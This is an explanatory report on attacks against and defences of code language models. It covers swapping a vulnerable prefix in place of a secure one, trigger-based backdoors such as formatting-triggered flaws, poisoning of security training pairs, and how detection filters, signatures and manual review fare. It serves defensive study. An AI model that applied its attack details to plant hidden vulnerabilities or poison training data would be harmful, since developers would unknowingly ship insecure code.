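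Ordinary programming tests would not reveal the swap. CodeGen-2.7B solved 12.5% of HumanEval problems in a single attempt with the vulnerable prefix and 11.7% with the secure prefix, while the base model solved 14.0%. The vulnerable prefix scored slightly higher than the secure one at all three model sizes, so a user whose prefix had been swapped might find the model a little more useful. He and Vechev say that preserving the model's programming ability is critical for hiding a malicious purpose. They had in mind the redistributed models and hostile completion services they warned about when they introduced SVEN.

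The prefix was much weaker on flaws outside its training data. It lowered the security rate from 53.4% to 44.7% on four such CWEs, and from 49.1% to 44.8% on another thirteen. Most of the effect on the first four came from three tasks, two of which involved loading untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code. An attacker who wanted a particular flaw would therefore do better to train a prefix on examples of that flaw than to rely on SVEN's.

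These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and how strongly a vulnerable prefix would affect a current model is unknown. But the results show what happens when someone attacks SVEN itself, so they are more relevant than most of the evidence from ordinary code models.

### Can a prefix add a flaw that the base model would never write?

A prefix has less power over a model than full fine-tuning does. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out why. In a single attention head, the prefix takes a share $\lambda$ of the attention and leaves the rest for the prompt. If the head gave position $j$ in the prompt a weight of $w_j$ before, it now gives that position

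$$w_j' = (1-\lambda)\,w_j$$

Suppose the head gave three tokens weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first token still gets twice as much as the second. Within that layer, the prefix cannot shift attention to code that previously received no weight. It can only scale down the existing weights and add its own vectors to the result.

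The next layer is more complicated, because the prefix has already changed that layer's input. Petrov and colleagues analysed two attention layers with nothing between them and a prefix of one vector. Let $t_i$ and $t_j$ be the outputs that the first layer would have produced at two positions without the prefix. Let $\mu$ be the vector that the prefix adds, $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ its shares at the two positions, and $H$ a fixed matrix from the base model. Apart from a constant factor, the score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ in the second layer is

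$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + \lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + \lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^\top H\mu$$

Only the first term compares the two positions, and it is the base model's comparison, scaled down. The other terms come from the prefix and can make the second layer attend more to certain kinds of token, but they can't give it a new rule for how two tokens relate. Full fine-tuning can add such a rule because it changes $H$.

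Later work broadly supports this account. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same result for a single layer and notes that a prefix in a lower layer changes what higher layers compute. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more. These findings are compatible because a prefix can take attention away from the prompt and affect later layers without changing the ratios within one layer.

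Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They trained one to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix never produced a correct answer. They then trained another model on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. When not told which task to do, this model performed one more or less at random. A prefix could make it perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

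Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a larger model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort the numbers and then add one with 93% accuracy, although it had never seen the two steps together. It failed to learn to count how often each number appeared, reaching only 1% accuracy. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills a model already has but can't teach it a completely new task.

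Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use probability theory to reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that starts with probabilities for many possible tasks and updates them as it reads. A prompt can shift these probabilities towards a task that was part of the model's training. If the required task is too different from those in training, they argue, only changing the weights will work.

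These limits offer little protection against ordinary vulnerabilities, because a model trained on public code has already learned to write them. It needs no new skill to join pieces of text into a database query or to leave out a check. As in the sorting experiments, the vulnerable prefix only has to select a behaviour the model already has. Petrov and colleagues argue similarly that prefixes can't create new hostile behaviour, so attacks that elicit harmful text succeed because safety training has only hidden the old behaviour.

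SVEN's results fit this account but do not prove it. The base model wrote only secure programs in one task on integer overflow and one on the use of freed memory, and adding the vulnerable prefix did not change that. But He and Vechev examined only about 230 to 240 valid programs for each task, so the base model might still make these mistakes up to about 1% of the time. The prefix also had little effect on some C tasks where the base model did make mistakes, so its failure on the first two tasks may reflect weak training on those flaws rather than a limit on what prefixes can do.

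However, the same three researchers proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that some pretrained models can approximate any continuous function when given a suitable prefix, even with a single attention head. The length of the prefix depends on the precision required, so the proof does not show that eight vectors could make CodeGen do anything. Their earlier paper describes a small experiment on LLaMA-7B, a general language model. When they tried each of its 32,000 tokens as the only input, they got 24,426 different continuations. They found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens by adjusting a single learned vector instead, and there may be more.

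A prefix could therefore produce some outputs that no short text prompt would. An attacker might be able to use one to make the model write something it had never seen, such as the address of a particular server, but the theory gives no reason to expect this to be easy. Petrov and colleagues studied mostly toy problems and left open how far the limits apply to large models.

### Prefixes that misbehave only on a trigger

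Under the attention formula, a trigger in the code could increase the prefix's influence on the output even though the prefix itself never changes. Suppose the weights in one head, before normalization, sum to 0.1 for the prefix and 9.9 for the prompt, so the prefix supplies 1% of the output. If the trigger raises the prefix's attention score by 3, its weight grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and its share rises to about 17%. An attacker could try to train a prefix whose harmful vectors get substantial attention only when the trigger is present.

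In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the attention on each prefix vector stayed nearly constant whatever the input, so those prefixes did not behave like this. But nobody had trained them to respond to a trigger.

Experiments on language tasks show that such training can succeed. In *PoisonPrompt*, Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) considered an attacker who sells or supplies learned prompts. They added a trigger to 5% of the training examples and changed the expected answers to ones the attacker wanted. They then trained the prompt on all the examples while searching for the trigger words that worked best. The language model's own weights stayed frozen.

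One of the attacked methods, P-Tuning v2, puts learned vectors into every layer, as SVEN does. The attack's success rate against it was between 98.9% and 100% on all six datasets and three models, the largest of which was LLaMA-7B. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger fell by less than 10%. The learned prompts had between 10 and 32 vectors, compared with 5 to 15 in SVEN's prefixes, so an attacker may not need a file much larger than SVEN's to hide a backdoor.

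In these tasks, however, the model only had to fill in one word, such as a verdict on a film review. A hijacked secure prefix would have to produce whole passages of secure code in normal use and working but vulnerable code after a trigger. Yao and colleagues also chose the trigger words for their effect and inserted them into the test questions. Someone attacking a code model would usually have to use a trigger that programmers already write, which might work less well. The results make a triggered secure prefix plausible but give little indication of how often it would succeed.

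The survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) describes an attack in which Du and colleagues trained a prompt that linked a trigger word to a chosen label whenever a language model loaded it. A second survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), reports an attack on prefixes for summarising and completing text, tasks closer to writing code. Poisoning between 1% and 10% of the training data gave two small models, T5-small and GPT-2, lasting harmful behaviour, and standard filters failed to find the poisoned samples.

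In SVEN's training set of 720 pairs, the same range would be about 7 to 72 pairs. The comparison is rough because SVEN's losses apply mainly to the changed code and every example has a correct counterpart.

### Adapters can change more than prefixes

An attacker could replace or retrain the LoRA adapter of a large SafeCoder model in the same ways. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) explains that a prefix changes only the output of the attention heads. Adapters can also change the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after the attention step.

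In the experiment on counting numbers, Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA to the feed-forward layers of a small model and reached 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values reached 0%. Attackers should therefore find it easier to use a malicious adapter than a malicious prefix to teach a model something new, including a flaw that the base model does not write.

Adapters can carry backdoors in code models too. After training on poisoned examples, a small code model with a LoRA adapter can write the attacker's code when a trigger appears and normal code otherwise. However, such a model has had no security training. An attacker targeting SafeCoder would need one adapter to hold both the security training and the backdoor. SafeCoder's losses might weaken a backdoor that conflicts with the security pairs, but would have less effect on one involving a flaw those pairs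 don't cover.

A backdoor that works in an adapter is also only weak evidence that the same backdoor would work in a prefix, because an adapter can alter parts of the model that a prefix cannot reach directly.

### What a signature can show

A checksum is a short number calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one value in a prefix will almost certainly change its checksum, so a user who knows the correct checksum can detect an altered file. The correct checksum has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control, because an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace both the file and a checksum posted on the same web page.

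A digital signature solves part of that problem. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and users check it with a matching public key. Someone who takes over the download page but does not have the secret key can't sign a replacement.

With SVEN, an honest publisher produces both a secure prefix and a vulnerable one. If the publisher signs both files with the same key, an attacker can replace the secure prefix with the vulnerable one, and the signature will still be valid. The signed information therefore needs to include whether the prefix is secure or vulnerable, along with its base model and version. The software must check all of this when it loads the prefix, not only at download, since an attacker with access to the server could swap the files later.

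A signature identifies who signed a prefix file and confirms that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the prefix is safe. If the publisher unknowingly trained the prefix on poisoned pairs, they will sign it in good faith and every signature check will pass. A dishonest publisher can also sign a triggered prefix, and it will pass the same checks.

Downloading only from trusted sources has a similar weakness. It makes a deliberate swap by the publisher less likely, but a reputable publisher can still use a poisoned dataset or lose control of an account. He and Vechev did not measure how much signatures or trusted sources help. How well these checks would work depends mostly on how people manage keys, accounts and servers, which experiments on a model's output do not measure.

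Deleting the vulnerable prefix after training doesn't affect the secure prefix. It stops attackers from using the copy on the user's system and prevents anyone from loading that copy by accident. It does little against an outsider, who can train another vulnerable prefix in about an hour. Chae and colleagues avoided the problem by not training a vulnerable prefix.

Another check is to compare the model's output with and without the prefix, and the SVEN experiments provide figures for this. In one SQL task, almost all of the roughly 25 valid programs in a batch were secure with the secure prefix, about two-thirds with no prefix, and about one in forty with the vulnerable prefix, so a single batch would be enough to expose a swap. In the two tasks involving the use of memory after its release, the security rate was 90% with either prefix, so generating more programs would do little to expose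 one.

Comparing a prefix only with the base model can also be misleading. The base model wrote secure code only 20% of the time on the cross-site scripting tasks, and the secure prefix raised this to 99%. If poisoned pairs weakened the prefix to, say, 70%, it would still look like a great improvement. Users should therefore also compare a prefix with its publisher's reported results. Even then, a prefix that responds only to a trigger would pass unless the test prompts happened to contain the trigger.

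Users who have the base model and the security pairs can train their own prefix instead of downloading one. This avoids the risk that someone swapped the prefix or trained it maliciously before the download, but the user's own prefix is only as trustworthy as the pairs.

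## Can screening the training data keep poison out?

Filters can catch nearly all poison of some kinds but miss most poison of other kinds. They work best when the poison contains something odd, such as a meaningless variable name, and worst when it is insecure code that looks normal. All the tests described here used ordinary code models, and the filters examined one program at a time. In a poisoned security pair, both programs may be genuine and only the labels wrong, so most of these filters would not detect the poison.

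### Static analysis

The simplest filter runs a static analyser over every training file and discards the files it flags. This works only if the poison contains insecure code, the analyser has a rule for that kind of code, and the code is in a place the analyser checks.

When all three conditions hold, screening can work very well. Aghakhani and colleagues tested an existing rule from Semgrep, an analyser that matches patterns in source code, on their plain attack for cross-site scripting, and the rule identified every poisoned file. But they knew which function to look for, and the rule would not help against COVERT, which puts the insecure code in comments.

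Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, ran a harder test with a broad set of Semgrep's security rules for Python. The training data had 1,200 descriptions paired with code, and the attack, designed by Cotroneo and colleagues, replaced secure code with insecure code and used no trigger. When 60 of these pairs were poisoned, Semgrep flagged 35 of them. It also flagged 80 of the 1,140 clean pairs, so only 30% of its alarms were correct.

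The number of false alarms fell from 91 with no poison to 38 with 240 poisoned examples. The poison replaced secure solutions to security-sensitive tasks, so the 53 false alarms that disappeared probably came from those solutions. If so, Semgrep had flagged about 22% of the replaced solutions, compared with 4% of the remaining clean code. Secure code for handling passwords or database queries can look much like insecure code for the same job. This matters for security pairs, because their secure halves are all code of this kind.

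### Near-duplicates

Attackers often make several poisoned files from one original, so the copies resemble each other. To find them, a defender can cut each file into short, overlapping runs of tokens and compare the runs. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in two files, a common measure of similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two files have 100 runs each and share 90 of them, they have 110 distinct runs in total, so their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. The defender groups files whose similarity is above a threshold and keeps one from each group.

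Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 poisoned files from ten originals, so an ideal near-duplicate filter could leave only ten. They argue, however, that an attacker could easily make the copies less alike, and they did not measure how well such a filter would work. Filtering adds little work, since builders of large datasets often remove duplicates anyway, and it keeps one copy of each innocent file. It would do nothing against poison written as separate programs.

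### Outliers inside the model

A poisoned model may process poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Two older methods, developed for image recognition, look for this difference in the model's internal vectors. They need a model trained on the suspect data, so the defender must train once to find the poison and again after removing it.

The first method, spectral signatures, takes the vector $r_i$ that the model computes for each example and subtracts the average vector $\mu$. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most and gives each example the score

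$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (r_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

An example's score is the square of its distance from the average in that direction, so an example 4 units away scores 16. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, assuming that the poison lies far from the average in the same direction. Versions for code use several directions, because programs vary in more ways than images do.

Activation clustering records the activity of the model's last hidden layer for each example, compresses these records and sorts the examples into two groups. The defender treats the smaller group as poison. But the method produces two groups even when all the data is clean. Improta found that, on a clean dataset and with the same model, one version of the method flagged about 1% of the examples and another flagged 61%.

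Neither method worked well on poison without a trigger. When 5% of the data was poisoned, spectral signatures found 28% of the poison with CodeT5+, 10% with CodeBERT and 8% with AST-T5. With CodeBERT, 5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, the same rate as picking examples at random. Real attacks may also need less than 5% poison, as Cotroneo and colleagues showed.

Even poison with a trigger can be hard to find. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) made triggers by replacing common code patterns with rare equivalents, such as a different kind of loop. They poisoned 10% of the training data and tested the two methods above and two newer ones, BadActs and DAN, which also examine a model's internal activity.

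On average, the four filters caught 18% of the restyled poison with CodeT5 and 21% with StarCoder, a larger code model. They caught an average of between 52% and 66% when the triggers renamed variables or inserted useless code. With StarCoder, BadActs and DAN flagged 2.4% and 3.5% of the restyled poison but more than 4.6% of the clean examples, so discarding what they flagged would have slightly increased the share of poison in the data.

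### How natural the code looks

Programmers write repetitive code, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of it. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this to build a filter called KillBadCode, on the assumption that a trigger makes code less predictable.

KillBadCode first trains a small model on about 2,000 clean programs to predict each token from the three before it. The model's average surprise at a program $s$ is its cross-entropy, $H(s)$. The filter then deletes one token at a time from each suspect program and measures the surprise again. If the surprise falls, it adds the difference to that token's total:

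$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\ H(s) - H(s \text{ without } t)\big)$$

The ten tokens with the highest totals count as possible triggers, and the filter deletes every example that contains one of them.

The method works because it adds up the differences over the whole dataset. Suppose an unusual but harmless name appears in one program, and deleting it lowers the surprise by 0.5. Deleting a trigger might lower it by only 0.02 in each program, but over 500 programs the total would be 10. ONION, an earlier filter for ordinary text, judges each program separately, and in one set of tests it wrongly flagged 69% of the clean examples.

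Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and, for each of four tasks, tested KillBadCode against five versions of attacks that insert useless code or rename variables. KillBadCode found all the poisoned examples in every test, but it also wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 23% of clean examples. The average was about 7% in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 8.3%. In code repair, the task closest to writing code, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 100% to about 4% and hardly affected the quality of the repairs.

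Larger language models were worse at detecting poison. When CodeBERT replaced the small model in one test, the filter found only 60% of the poison and flagged 65% of the clean examples. Sun and colleagues suggest that a large model uses the whole program to make its predictions, so one strange token affects them less.

The filter still caught about 95% of the poison from attacks designed to get past it with more natural triggers. A very common word looked natural as a trigger, but the attack worked poorly because the word also appeared in so many clean programs.

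KillBadCode does not cover triggers in comments. It would probably also miss poison without a trigger, though Sun and colleagues did not test this. A 1024-bit RSA key, for example, is insecure but not unusual, so a model of natural code is unlikely to flag it.

### Detectors trained on known poison

A defender can also train a classifier on labelled examples of clean and poisoned code. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) presents one called CodeGarrison. It uses three existing models to convert each program into vectors, which a neural network then uses to classify the program as clean or poisoned. This method relies on future poison resembling the poison in its training data.

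The data consisted of 250,000 Java programs, half of them poisoned by four automatic techniques that mainly rename variables or add useless code. CodeGarrison classified between 90% and 96% of programs correctly, depending on the technique. To imitate a new attack, Ghannoum and Ghafari left out each technique in turn from the training data and tested the detector on it. Accuracy stayed above 92% for three techniques. It fell to 60.9% for CodeFooler, which changes the vectors very little, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a test set that was half poisoned.

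None of these techniques plants insecure code for a model to learn. Ghannoum and Ghafari also report that CodeGarrison beat ONION, but they give two conflicting sets of figures for ONION, around 50% and around 90%, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The table compares the filters. Some of the rates for Semgrep, spectral signatures and CodeGarrison are calculated from other figures that the researchers reported.

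| Filter | Poison tested | Share of data poisoned | Poison caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (Improta) | Insecure code, no trigger | 5% | 58% | 7% |
| Spectral signatures (Improta, three models) | Insecure code, no trigger | 5% | 8–28% | 6–10% |
| Spectral signatures (Ye and colleagues, two models) | Restyled code | 10% | 19–30% | 3–4% |
| Activation clustering (Ye and colleagues, two models) | Restyled code | 10% | 16–48% | 23–26% |
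| KillBadCode (Sun and colleagues) | Inserted code or renamed variables | 1% | 100% | 0.5–23% |
| CodeGarrison, known techniques (Ghannoum and Ghafari) | Mainly renamed variables or inserted code | 50% | 91–97% | 7–11% |
| CodeGarrison, CodeFooler left out of training | Renamed variables, methods and parameters | 50% | 77% | 55% |

### Rewriting code instead of discarding it

A defender who cannot find a trigger may still be able to remove it by rewriting all the training code in one style. Ye and colleagues tried this on an attack that succeeded 89% of the time. When they standardised the construct that contained the trigger, the success rate fell to 7%. Standardising a different construct had no effect. When the standard form was the trigger itself, the success rate rose to 99%.

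They also asked ten language models to rewrite poisoned programs. This removed 78% to 100% of the inserted or renamed triggers, but only 48% to 77% of the restyled ones. They consider rewriting too slow and expensive for millions of files.

Rewriting could also cause problems with security pairs. SVEN and SafeCoder find the security-related code by comparing the two halves of a pair. If a language model rewrote each half separately, it could introduce unrelated differences, which training would treat as part of the fix.

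### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an attacker has planted 100 poisoned files in a dataset of 100,000. A filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean files. It raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, or 5,085 in total, so only about one alarm in 57 is true. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, and the filter catches a share $r$ of the poison and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean files, the share of alarms that are true is

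$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half the alarms in this example to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the clean files, but the lowest rate in the table is 0.5%.

This is less of a problem if the defender discards every flagged file. A large dataset can usually spare 5% of its clean files, and only ten poisoned ones would remain. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 1,000 files to get 100 through. The 90% detection rate is also an average, and the filter may catch nearly all or almost none of the poisoned files made in the same way.

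At five minutes per file, checking the 5,085 flagged files by hand would take one person about 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

The same arithmetic applies to the published results. In one test, Sun and colleagues reported that 96% of KillBadCode's alarms were true, with 3.8% of clean examples wrongly flagged. Those figures fit a dataset that is half poison, but their experiments used 1% poison, and at that rate only about 21% of the alarms would be true. CodeGarrison was tested on data that was half poison. At one poisoned file in a thousand, only about 1% of its alarms would be true.

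### Why security pairs need a different check

A security dataset contains vulnerable code on purpose. Each of SVEN's 720 training pairs includes a vulnerable program, which is required to compute the training losses. With 20% of the data poisoned, Semgrep caught 62% of the insecure programs in Improta's tests. At that rate, discarding everything it flagged would remove about 450 of SVEN's vulnerable programs. It also wouldn't distinguish swapped pairs from correct ones, because swapping doesn't change which two programs a pair contains.

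Removing near-duplicates would be just as destructive. The halves of a SafeCoder pair differ in only about 9% of their tokens on average, so a near-duplicate filter could delete one half of many pairs. The defender should compare whole pairs instead, and could also look for two pairs that contain the same programs with opposite labels.

An analyser is more useful for checking whether the labels are right. The defender runs it on both halves of each pair and compares the results with the labels:

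| Half labelled "vulnerable" | Half labelled "secure" | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | The labels are probably right |
| Not flagged | Flagged | The labels may be swapped |
| Flagged | Flagged | The fix is incomplete, or the second alarm is false |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | The analyser cannot judge this pair |

Improta's figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct pairs screening would remove. If the analyser flags 62% of vulnerable programs and 22% of secure ones, and its errors on the two halves of a pair are independent, it will flag only the half labelled vulnerable in 48% of correct pairs (0.62 × 0.78) and 8% of swapped pairs (0.22 × 0.38). If SVEN's training set contained ten swapped pairs, keeping only the pairs that pass this test would let about one through, but would remove about half of the correct pairs. The errors are unlikely to be independent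 in practice, since the two halves share most of their code.

### What SafeCoder's CodeQL check would stop

SafeCoder already runs a similar check on the pairs it collects, but it scans whole projects. A commit passes if it removes every flaw of a given type that CodeQL can find. This should normally stop the simplest kind of false fix, a commit described as fixing a flaw that it actually introduces, as long as CodeQL can detect the flaw.

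However, code that passes the check may still be insecure, because a commit could remove one type of flaw and add another. The check also applies to the commit as a whole, while the dataset contains every function the commit changed. He and colleagues criticise older datasets for labelling all code before a commit as vulnerable and all code after it as secure, since some of the changes may be unrelated to security. CodeQL reduces that problem but does not confirm the label of each function.

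The check does not cover the SVEN pairs or the ordinary instruction data, and it cannot detect changes made to the file afterwards. It also removes a lot of data, since fewer than 1% of the candidate commits became confirmed fixes.

### What manual review would stop

A person reviewing SVEN's pairs can check whether each change fixes the flaw, which no general filter does. The reviewer should easily notice an obvious swap, such as a "fix" that shortens an RSA key. A hidden trigger would not help the attacker much here, because the reviewer can see that the label is wrong without recognising the trigger. Reviewers are more likely to miss a mistake when a function's security depends on code elsewhere in the project.

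Ye and colleagues came closest to measuring what reviewers miss. They asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to look for poisoned programs, and took a majority vote in each group. The groups found 92% and 100% of the poisoned programs that contained useless code, but only 42% and 50% of the restyled ones. These reviewers were looking for triggers and each had to read 450 programs, so the results may underestimate what a security expert would find in a set of labelled pairs. No comparable study has measured how many deliberately false fixes a reviewer would catch.

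Reading a finished dataset is more manageable than the slow work of selecting pairs by hand. At five minutes per pair, one person would need about 106 hours to read the 1,268 pairs in SafeCoder's combined dataset. A second, independent reader would double the hours but make it harder for one dishonest or careless reviewer to let a bad pair through.

A partly trained model should have a much higher loss on a swapped pair than on a correct one, so a defender could train on most of the pairs, calculate the loss on the rest and review those with the highest loss first. In a related method, Sun and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, used it to predict the labels of the flagged examples, and excluded only those whose labels conflicted with the predictions. This reduced false alarms but took more time. Neither approach would help much with SafeCoder's rarest classes, where the model may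 have no other example to learn from.

### Recording where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where each training example came from and who has changed it since. It could help detect swapped labels, because a project's history shows which version of the code came first.

Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and history. A dataset that lists the identifier for each pair is therefore pinned to exact commits, and anyone can fetch the original code, rebuild the pair and compare it with the published one. The comparison would reveal any swapped labels. He and colleagues name the commit behind their RSA example, so a reader can check at least that pair.

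Pinning to a commit does not help if the commit was malicious, because it preserves the bad code. It also does not show who originally wrote the code, since the commit may contain code copied from another project.

Accepting code only from known contributors would make it harder to submit false fixes. But an attacker can take over a trusted account or build up a reputation before submitting harmful code. Popularity is weak evidence too, because attackers can inflate a project's stars and forks, as Ye and colleagues point out. They recommend auditing contributors and submissions for anomalies but did not test this, so there are no detection or false-positive rates to compare with those of the other filters.

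Limiting the number of pairs from each contributor might be more practical. With a limit of two, an attacker would need at least five accounts to supply ten bad pairs. The limit would do little to protect classes with one or two examples, where a single bad pair could be enough to poison the class.

Recording commit identifiers is easy during collection but can be difficult later, especially for pairs that passed through other datasets, as SVEN's did. Excluding unknown contributors has a bigger drawback, because it removes genuine fixes. SafeCoder has so few examples of some flaws in some languages that rejecting one contributor could leave the model with no training on them.

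## Does security tuning or later repair remove a backdoor?

In the closest published test, adding a secure prefix to backdoored code models cut the attack success rate to about 20% but also left almost half of the generated code unable to compile. Other repairs have removed backdoors from ordinary code models when the trigger was a particular word or name. The backdoor in the prefix test was instead triggered by the formatting of the programmer's code, and further training barely weakened it.

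### How formatting can act as a trigger

Many programmers leave the layout of their code to a formatter, a tool that decides where lines break and how much indentation they get. These two versions of a Python statement do exactly the same thing:

```python
total = add(price, tax, shipping)
```

```python
total = add(
    price,
    tax,
    shipping,
)
```

Spaces and line breaks are part of the text a model reads, so a model can learn to tell the two layouts apart. *Poison with Style*, presented by Tran and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this to build a backdoor. In the paper's scenario, an attacker trains the backdoor into an open code model and publishes the whole model. A developer downloads it, connects it to an editor that already formats code in the trigger style, and asks it to complete a function that handles a sign-up form. The style triggers the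 backdoor, and the model writes a function that does not check the input properly.

Ye and colleagues advise against using layout as a trigger, because formatters often erase unusual spacing before anyone trains on the code. That is a problem for an attacker who plants oddly spaced code in public projects, but in the attack by Tran and colleagues, the victim's own formatter produces the trigger. Visual Studio Code plugins for two such formatters have more than 4.7 million users.

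### What the backdoored models wrote

Tran and colleagues trained a separate backdoored model for each of five flaws, mainly using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a leading open code model in 2025. They tested each model on 800 generated programs and 170 to 618 real scripts from public projects, and checked the results with CodeQL. The table shows the share of prompts that led to vulnerable code. All columns except the last are for prompts in the trigger style.

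| Flaw | Generated tests, original model | Generated tests, backdoored model | Real code, original model | Real code, backdoored model | Real code without the trigger, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 1.9% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 15.7% | 87.6% | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 16.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
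| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 15.6% | 94.1% | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

For CWE-20, the original model wrote vulnerable code for 3.4% of the real scripts, with or without the trigger. Someone who tested the backdoored model without the trigger would see that figure rise only to 5.8%, about 15 more vulnerable programs out of 618.

SQL injection was the hardest flaw to plant. Tran and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's earlier safety training, but their other results do not clearly support that explanation. Llama 3.3, which they describe as heavily trained for safety, wrote the flaw in 71.7% of triggered tests, while a DeepSeek model did so in 27.5%.

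Formatting also worked better as a trigger than a fixed phrase did. The attack succeeded on 67.2% of the generated SQL tests with formatting and 27.5% with a phrase. On the path traversal tests, it succeeded on 87.6% with formatting and 70.3% with a phrase. Tran and colleagues suggest that a style is easier for the model to detect because it runs through the whole script.

The backdoors lowered the model's scores on coding tests. The share of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt fell from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%, depending on the flaw. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. Eight of these ten drops exceed five percentage points, although the paper's abstract reports "less than a 5% drop". A user who compared the backdoored model with the original might notice the larger drops.

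Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the training examples and to judge the results, so the success rates apply to flaws that CodeQL can detect.

### How much control the attacker needed

This attack requires a lot of training data. The researchers first trained the model on 100,258 real scripts in five styles so that it would learn to recognise formatting. They then planted each backdoor using 13,638 to 32,706 training examples. Half of these paired the trigger with vulnerable code, and the other half contained secure code without the trigger. By comparison, Aghakhani and colleagues used 160 poisoned files to plant their flaws.

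The attacker also needs to control the order of training. When Tran and colleagues mixed the two sets and trained a smaller model on them in a single round, no backdoor formed. The model wrote vulnerable code about as often as the original, even though 15% to 25% of the data was meant to create the backdoor. The researchers attribute this to the large number of unrelated style examples. Aghakhani and colleagues succeeded with poison in 0.2% of their data, so the failure may be due more to this training setup than to poisoning in general.

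The results therefore show what the publisher of a whole model can do, but not whether someone who slips examples into a public dataset could create the same backdoor.

### What the secure prefix did

Tran and colleagues applied SVEN's prefix method to the backdoored models. The share of generated code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%, and the attack success rate fell to about 20%. They attribute the lower attack success rate mainly to the drop in code that compiled, and they consider the method impractical as a defence.

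Broken code probably explains only part of the drop. Without the prefix, the attack succeeded on an average of 87% of the triggered generated tests. If the prefix had broken programs at random and done nothing else, the rate would have fallen to about 47%:

$$87\% \times \frac{53}{99} \approx 47\%$$

Either the prefix steered some programs towards secure code, or it broke vulnerable programs more often than secure ones. If only code that compiles can count as vulnerable, about 38% of the compiled programs were vulnerable (20/53), compared with about 88% before. The security rate was therefore roughly 62%, far below the 92.3% that SVEN's secure prefix achieved on CodeGen-2.7B. These estimates are rough because Tran and colleagues report a single rounded success rate, not one for each flaw.

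The damage the prefix does to code is also hard to explain. On a clean model, the prefix lowered the share of programming problems solved from 78.5% to 66.6%, a relative loss of about 15%, similar to what He and Vechev saw on CodeGen-2.7B. The drop in code that compiles is much larger on the backdoored models, and may reflect a poor match between the prefix's training data and the test prompts. A better-fitted prefix might break fewer programs, but it might also leave more of the backdoor's vulnerable code working.

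### Why a secure prefix might leave the backdoor in place

Tran and colleagues did not test why the prefix left so much vulnerable code. One hypothesis is that the prefix never learned to counter the trigger, because its training pairs may not have included the trigger. A pair about SQL injection trains the prefix to make the safe query more likely in ordinary code. In triggered code, the backdoor makes the unsafe query more likely, and the prefix would not have been trained to offset that increase.

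A rough calculation shows how a backdoor could still produce vulnerable code often, even with a secure prefix. In the real-code tests for CWE-20, the backdoor raised the vulnerable share on triggered prompts from 3.4% to 90.9%, which multiplies the odds of vulnerable code by about 284. SVEN's secure prefix lowered CodeGen-2.7B's vulnerable share from 40.9% to 7.7%, which divides the odds by about 8. If both changes applied to the same model's odds, it would still write vulnerable code on about 55% of triggered prompts. The figures come from different models and tasks, so this is only an illustration.

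SVEN's KL loss could make the problem worse, because it trains the prefix to match the base model's behaviour on unchanged code, even if the base model has a backdoor. Training would then do little to stop the model from inserting a flaw in a part of the program that the fixes never touch.

SafeCoder has no KL loss, but its security pairs may also lack the trigger. Its unlikelihood loss trains the model directly against vulnerable code, so it might weaken a backdoor more than training on secure code alone would. Tran and colleagues did not test this.

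### Safety prompts and further training

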